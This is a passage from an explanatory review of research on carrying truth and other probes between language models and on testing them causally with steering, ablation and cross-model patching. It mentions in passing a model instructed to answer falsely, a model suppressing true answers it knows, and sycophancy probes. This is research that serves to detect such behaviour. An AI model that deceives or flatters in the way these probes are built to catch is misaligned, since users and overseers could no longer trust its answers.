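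The effect on probes was smaller. Probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 after transfer, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when the map paired layers by relative depth. When Sudakov and colleagues instead weighted the layers by their CKA, AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, the lowest of all the methods. High CKA was therefore a poor guide to which layers to use when transferring a probe. None of the methods they compared was a Procrustes rotation, so their result doesn't contradict the success of rotations.

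Probes for a model's own errors are also harder to transfer than probes for true statements, because the labels differ between models. Alpman and Altun saw this with sycophancy, where the models' labels agreed on only 70% of the directly comparable prompts. The disagreement accounted for nearly all the performance that mean-difference probes lost in transfer on those prompts.

Results for small models from different families can be much weaker. In an informal experiment with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, a topic probe transferred from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B reached 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained on the 3B model itself. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for topic, 64% for toxicity and about chance for sentiment. Model size may not be the main reason, because the experiment also used regression maps, logistic probes and the pair of layers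 with the highest CKA, and the larger studies suggest that each of these choices hurts transfer.

### What else could make a probe transfer

If a truth probe transferred from one model to another has a high AUROC, the two models have corresponding features that help distinguish true statements from false ones, but those features might not represent truth.

A probe may also transfer because both models represent the same feature of the wording. Chen and colleagues give some reason to worry about this: in GPT-2, features that reflect sentence structure transferred more consistently than those that reflect meaning. The control is a wording-only floor like Garg's, a text classifier trained on the statements used for the probe in A and tested on the statements used in B. It uses neither model, so the same floor applies to every pair. Alpman and Altun's text classifiers reached 0.59 and 0.73 on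 XSTest, compared with 0.97 for the transferred probes. For TruthfulQA, they report that length alone predicts the label no better than 0.54, which rules out length but not other features of the wording. Tsatsos's results show why every test set needs its own floor. The probes for unsafe prompts beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but by as little as 0.03 on a second collection, where they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It also helps to design the labels so that wording doesn't predict them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* does this by balancing the labels so that the answer alone gives no information about them.

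The shared feature could also be a high-variance one that happens to correlate with truth. This is a serious possibility because high-variance directions transfer best and mean-difference probes rely on them most. In the Paris example, suppose 75% of the affirmative statements are true but only 25% of the negated ones. The mean-difference direction in model A is then (3, 2), which points mostly along polarity. If the anchors have the same coordinates in both models, the map carries this direction into model B unchanged, and its AUROC there is 0.75. B's own mean-difference probe also has an AUROC of 0.75, so retention is 100% even though B has no general truth direction.

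To control for this, researchers can score the carried probe within groups that share the suspected feature, or on matched pairs. In this example, the probe scores 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones, which exposes the problem. Researchers can also carry probes for unrelated labels that account for a similar share of the variance. If those probes keep as much of their performance, the transfer reflects a general match between the models' main directions and is little evidence about truth in particular.

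Finally, a flexible map could create a correspondence that the models don't have. The simplest protection is to use a rotation. As a control, researchers can refit the map after shuffling the anchors in one model, or after replacing one model's weights with random ones. In *Linear operators between language model families*, a single linear map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 explained 44% of the variance with trained weights and 4% with random ones. An overly flexible map is the least likely of the three explanations for Alpman and Altun's main result, since they used a rotation fitted on Wikipedia sentences and more flexible maps did worse. But neither control would detect a map that learns about truth from unlabelled true and false statements, so anyone who uses such statements as anchors should also report the score with neutral anchors.

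## Testing whether the shared direction does the same work

A truth probe transferred from one model to another can work even if neither model uses the feature it detects to answer questions. The feature may be a by-product of earlier layers that no later layer uses. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along that direction and see whether the output changes.

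### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state. In model A of the Paris example, "Paris is in Japan" has the state (3, −1). Adding (0, 2) gives (3, 1), which is the state of "Paris is in France". If later layers use the second coordinate to distinguish true statements from false ones, the model should treat the false statement as true.

Ablating a direction w of length 1 removes it from the hidden state h by replacing h with h − (w·h)w. Ablating (0, 1) changes the hidden states of both affirmative Paris statements to (3, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

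Patching replaces one whole hidden state with another. To patch between models, researchers take a state from a donor model, map it into the target model's space, and insert it while the target processes a different text.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the model may rarely use that direction otherwise. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction. Patching tests whether the target can use the donor's state at all, but doesn't show which part of that state caused the effect.

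### Readable directions that do little

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly, then asked it to judge factual statements as "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each of the model's hidden states with a small number of active features, drawn here from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

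Ablating features near the top of both rankings (shared features) changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe (probe-only features) changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. Part of the gap between shared and probe-only features is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the output. The gap was also smaller on held-out statements, where the figures were 12% for shared features and 9% for probe-only features. The weak effect of the probe-only features on answers is more informative, because removing them shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features did.

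Such a test is also easy to misread. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, but accuracy did not rise. The shared features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not the statement is true.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a clearer failure in Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the true answer, ablating the probe's direction never restored it, while ablating the direction for the false word restored it in 11.

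### Why the best probe can be a poor push

The best direction for reading truth from a hidden state can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has the coordinates (t + z, z), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and z is unrelated variation such as topic. The best probe is (1, −1), because it subtracts z and leaves exactly t. The mean-difference direction, (2, 0), gives a noisier reading because it leaves z in. But adding (2, 0) to a false statement's state produces exactly the state of a true statement on the same topic. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which can disrupt later layers that use it.

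In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness with TruthfulQA and sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews, using a layer about 44% of the way through each model. For each model and concept, they computed a range of directions similar to the range Alpman and Altun used for probes. It runs from a discriminant, which corrects for variation within the classes, to the mean difference. The position in this range depends on λ, which is added to the within-class variance in every direction before the correction. A larger λ gives a result closer to the mean difference. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

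A direction could appear to steer well merely because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects, defined as the average change (KL divergence) in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

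Probes worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Much of this gap follows from the angle between the two directions. Across both concepts, their cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along the λ = τ direction only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along the mean difference.

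A direction can also steer well but be a poor probe. Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of just 0.60, but steering along it raised the probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one by a factor of about 1.75. The model may still give the false answer if that answer was much more likely before steering.

Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, some intermediate directions steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

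### Carrying a probe and carrying a push

Probes and pushes also need different rules when they move between models. For each pair of models, Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts to fit one map in each direction:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA

If a push changes model A's state by δ, the mapped state in model B changes by M_AB δ, since the constant b_AB cancels. A probe w instead gives a score, w·h_A. To compute that score from B's state, we first have to map the state back into A, which gives w·(M_BA h_B) plus a constant. This equals (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B, so the rules are:

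carried push = M_AB δ

carried probe = M_BAᵀ w

In the Paris example, model C's second coordinate is nine times as large as model A's, so a push of (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 9) in C. A probe with weights (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 1/9) in C, which gives every statement the same score as before. The cosine between the converted push and the converted probe is only 0.22. For a rotation, the two rules give the same answer, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

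Using the wrong rule can ruin the test. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for pushes to carry probes into Gemma, retention fell to between −10% and 17%. When they used the rule for probes to carry Gemma's truthfulness push into the other models, the push had a slightly negative effect.

With the right rules, the carried directions kept these shares of the performance of the target's own directions:

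| Source → target | Truth: probe | Truth: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe columns show how much of the above-chance AUROC was retained, which ranges from 81% to 91%. The steering columns show the effect of the mean difference carried over from the source as a percentage of the effect of the target's own, which ranges from 44% to 93%. The percentage was lower for steering than for probing in 11 of the 12 cases.

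Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a share of at least 80% as strong and a share below 50% as weak. By these criteria, nine of the twelve cases are inconclusive, mostly because the share for steering fell between the two thresholds. Truth from Llama to Gemma counts as shared for probing but not for steering. Two sentiment cases count as shared for both, but none of the truth cases do.

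The gap between probing and steering is also smaller than it looks, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 loses a third of the separation between the classes, its AUROC falls only to about 0.88, which is still 82% retention. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65–79%. They kept more than steering did in all six truth cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. The twelve cases are also not independent, because they come from only three models.

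The quality of the maps is a bigger concern. They explained 48–70% of the variance on held-out neutral text, but only 13–26% on the TruthfulQA texts and 23–47% on the reviews. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that part of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than the models. An obvious next step is to steer with a rotation, which they used only to transfer probes. It transferred the truth probes about as well as the ridge maps did.

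A push carried over from another model can work even if it doesn't resemble the target model's own push. The sentiment pushes carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they achieved about 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

Another experiment looked at whether a model could answer a trivia question. Probes carried from one model to another kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance. Carried pushes had 30–79% of the effect of the target model's own push, measured by how often the model replaced uncertain wrong answers with "I don't know". Even this range may overstate how well the pushes transfer. In Qwen, the push carried from Llama raised such abstentions by 12 percentage points, but a random push with the same side effect raised them by 9.

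### Moving facts, topics and words between models

Sadeghi and Becker's TruthfulQA experiment is the only one of these cross-model tests that concerns truth. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 transferred other kinds of content between models, and some had stronger results.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* patched facts about capital cities between small models, each trained on only one language. The researchers first fitted a rotation for each layer on translated sentences. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and took its hidden states at the country's name. They then rotated these states and inserted them into another model at the name of a different country, from a chosen layer up to the last. A trial succeeded if the first country's capital became more likely.

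| Inserted state | Success rate over five target languages |
|---|---|
| The target model's own state for the donor country | 76–98% |
| Rotated English state | 66–85% |
| Random state with similar statistics | about 50% |
| English state without rotation | below 50% |

The rotation worked on a task and at a text position that weren't used to fit it, which is good evidence that the models can use each other's representations of countries. But the paper describes its successes as flipped predictions, while its measure counts any rise in probability, however small. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language based on the results. In a further English-to-German test with a fixed starting layer, the rotation beat the random state on all seven kinds of fact, clearly on the four with the most data.

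These patches transferred the country the prompt was about, which is evidence for a shared world model. They don't test for a shared truth label, because the prompts contained no true or false statements.

The other patching study from August 2026 had much weaker results. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small neural networks to map hidden states between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. For three ordered pairs, a mapped state identified the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped state after the prompt "Answer:" and checked whether the generated text most resembled the source question.

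Transferring a state from Qwen2 to Phi-3 worked in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. It never worked in the two pairs with Mistral as the target. Even when the transfer worked, little more than a topic carried over. For example, the state for "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle.

Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that model size, instruction tuning, the choice of layer or the compressed number format could explain the failures. Patching only one layer could also explain them. The cross-lingual study patched every layer from its starting point onwards because later computation suppresses single-layer patches. The failures are therefore weak evidence that Mistral represents the questions differently, but they show that a good match between hidden states doesn't guarantee an effect on the output.

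*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) avoids the problem of readable but unused directions by starting from the output. The method estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, on average over many texts. It then combines this estimate with the weights that score each possible next word. This gives each word a vector, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

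The arrangement of these vectors was similar across language models from different families. Debiased CKA was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the output weights alone and 0.002 after shuffling the words. Murphy and Brostow then fitted rotations on 6,000 words and used them to map vectors for 300 other words between models. A push towards "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor", so they checked whether each mapped vector affected other words in the same way as the target model's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map. The rotation therefore achieved 92% of the best linear map's correlation, which doesn't mean that it reproduced 92% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

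*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) makes the more direct comparison for general concepts. It used a rotation to transfer steering vectors into a Llama model, where they scored 5.6 points lower on the paper's faithfulness measure than vectors computed in Llama itself. Rotations can therefore preserve much of a steering effect, so it is more plausible that Sadeghi and Becker's maps caused some of the losses they found.

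None of this establishes that a push towards truth transfers. A vector can make the word "true" more likely without responding to whether a statement is true, as the one-sided answer changes in Gemma suggest. Researchers could use Murphy and Brostow's method to check how much of each model's truth direction lies along its vectors for "true" and "false".

### What a failed intervention can mean

If a truth direction mapped from model A has no effect in model B, the two models may encode truth differently, but a poor map, the wrong layer or redundancy can produce the same result. Testing B's own truth direction first helps, because if it also has no effect, the test provides little evidence about whether the models share a truth direction.

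The choice of layer matters because a probe can detect information that the model may no longer be using. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering along the mean difference changed the answer margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but only 0.011 at layer 28. Probe performance is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

Redundancy mainly affects ablation. If two perpendicular directions contain the same truth signal, removing one leaves the other, and the model's behavior can stay the same. This could happen with the perpendicular truth directions that Ying and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B. It could also explain why removing correctness directions changed so few answers in Usama and Chang's experiments. Researchers can check for redundancy by training a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe still predicts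 truth, they should remove its direction too and repeat, then compare the results with those from removing the same number of random directions.

Counting only changed answers can also hide an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read the truth perfectly, but the rate of truthful answers was zero both before and after steering along a truth direction. Steering could have made the true answers much more likely without making any of them the most likely, so it is better to measure changes in probability as well as changed answers.

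If B's own direction works and the carried one fails, the cause is either the map or a difference in how the models encode truth. Carrying a push for another concept through the same map can help show which, but only if the map fits the texts for both concepts equally well. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, truth pushes kept 44–69% of their effect and sentiment pushes kept 65–93%. The maps also fitted the truth texts less well, so this gap may not mean that the models share less about truth.

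Sadeghi and Becker were rightly cautious about this. They decided in advance that they would conclude two models share neither the probe nor the push only if the map explained at least 80% as much variance on the concept's texts as on neutral texts. For truth, none of their maps came close to that threshold, so their experiment could not have shown that two models encode truth differently.
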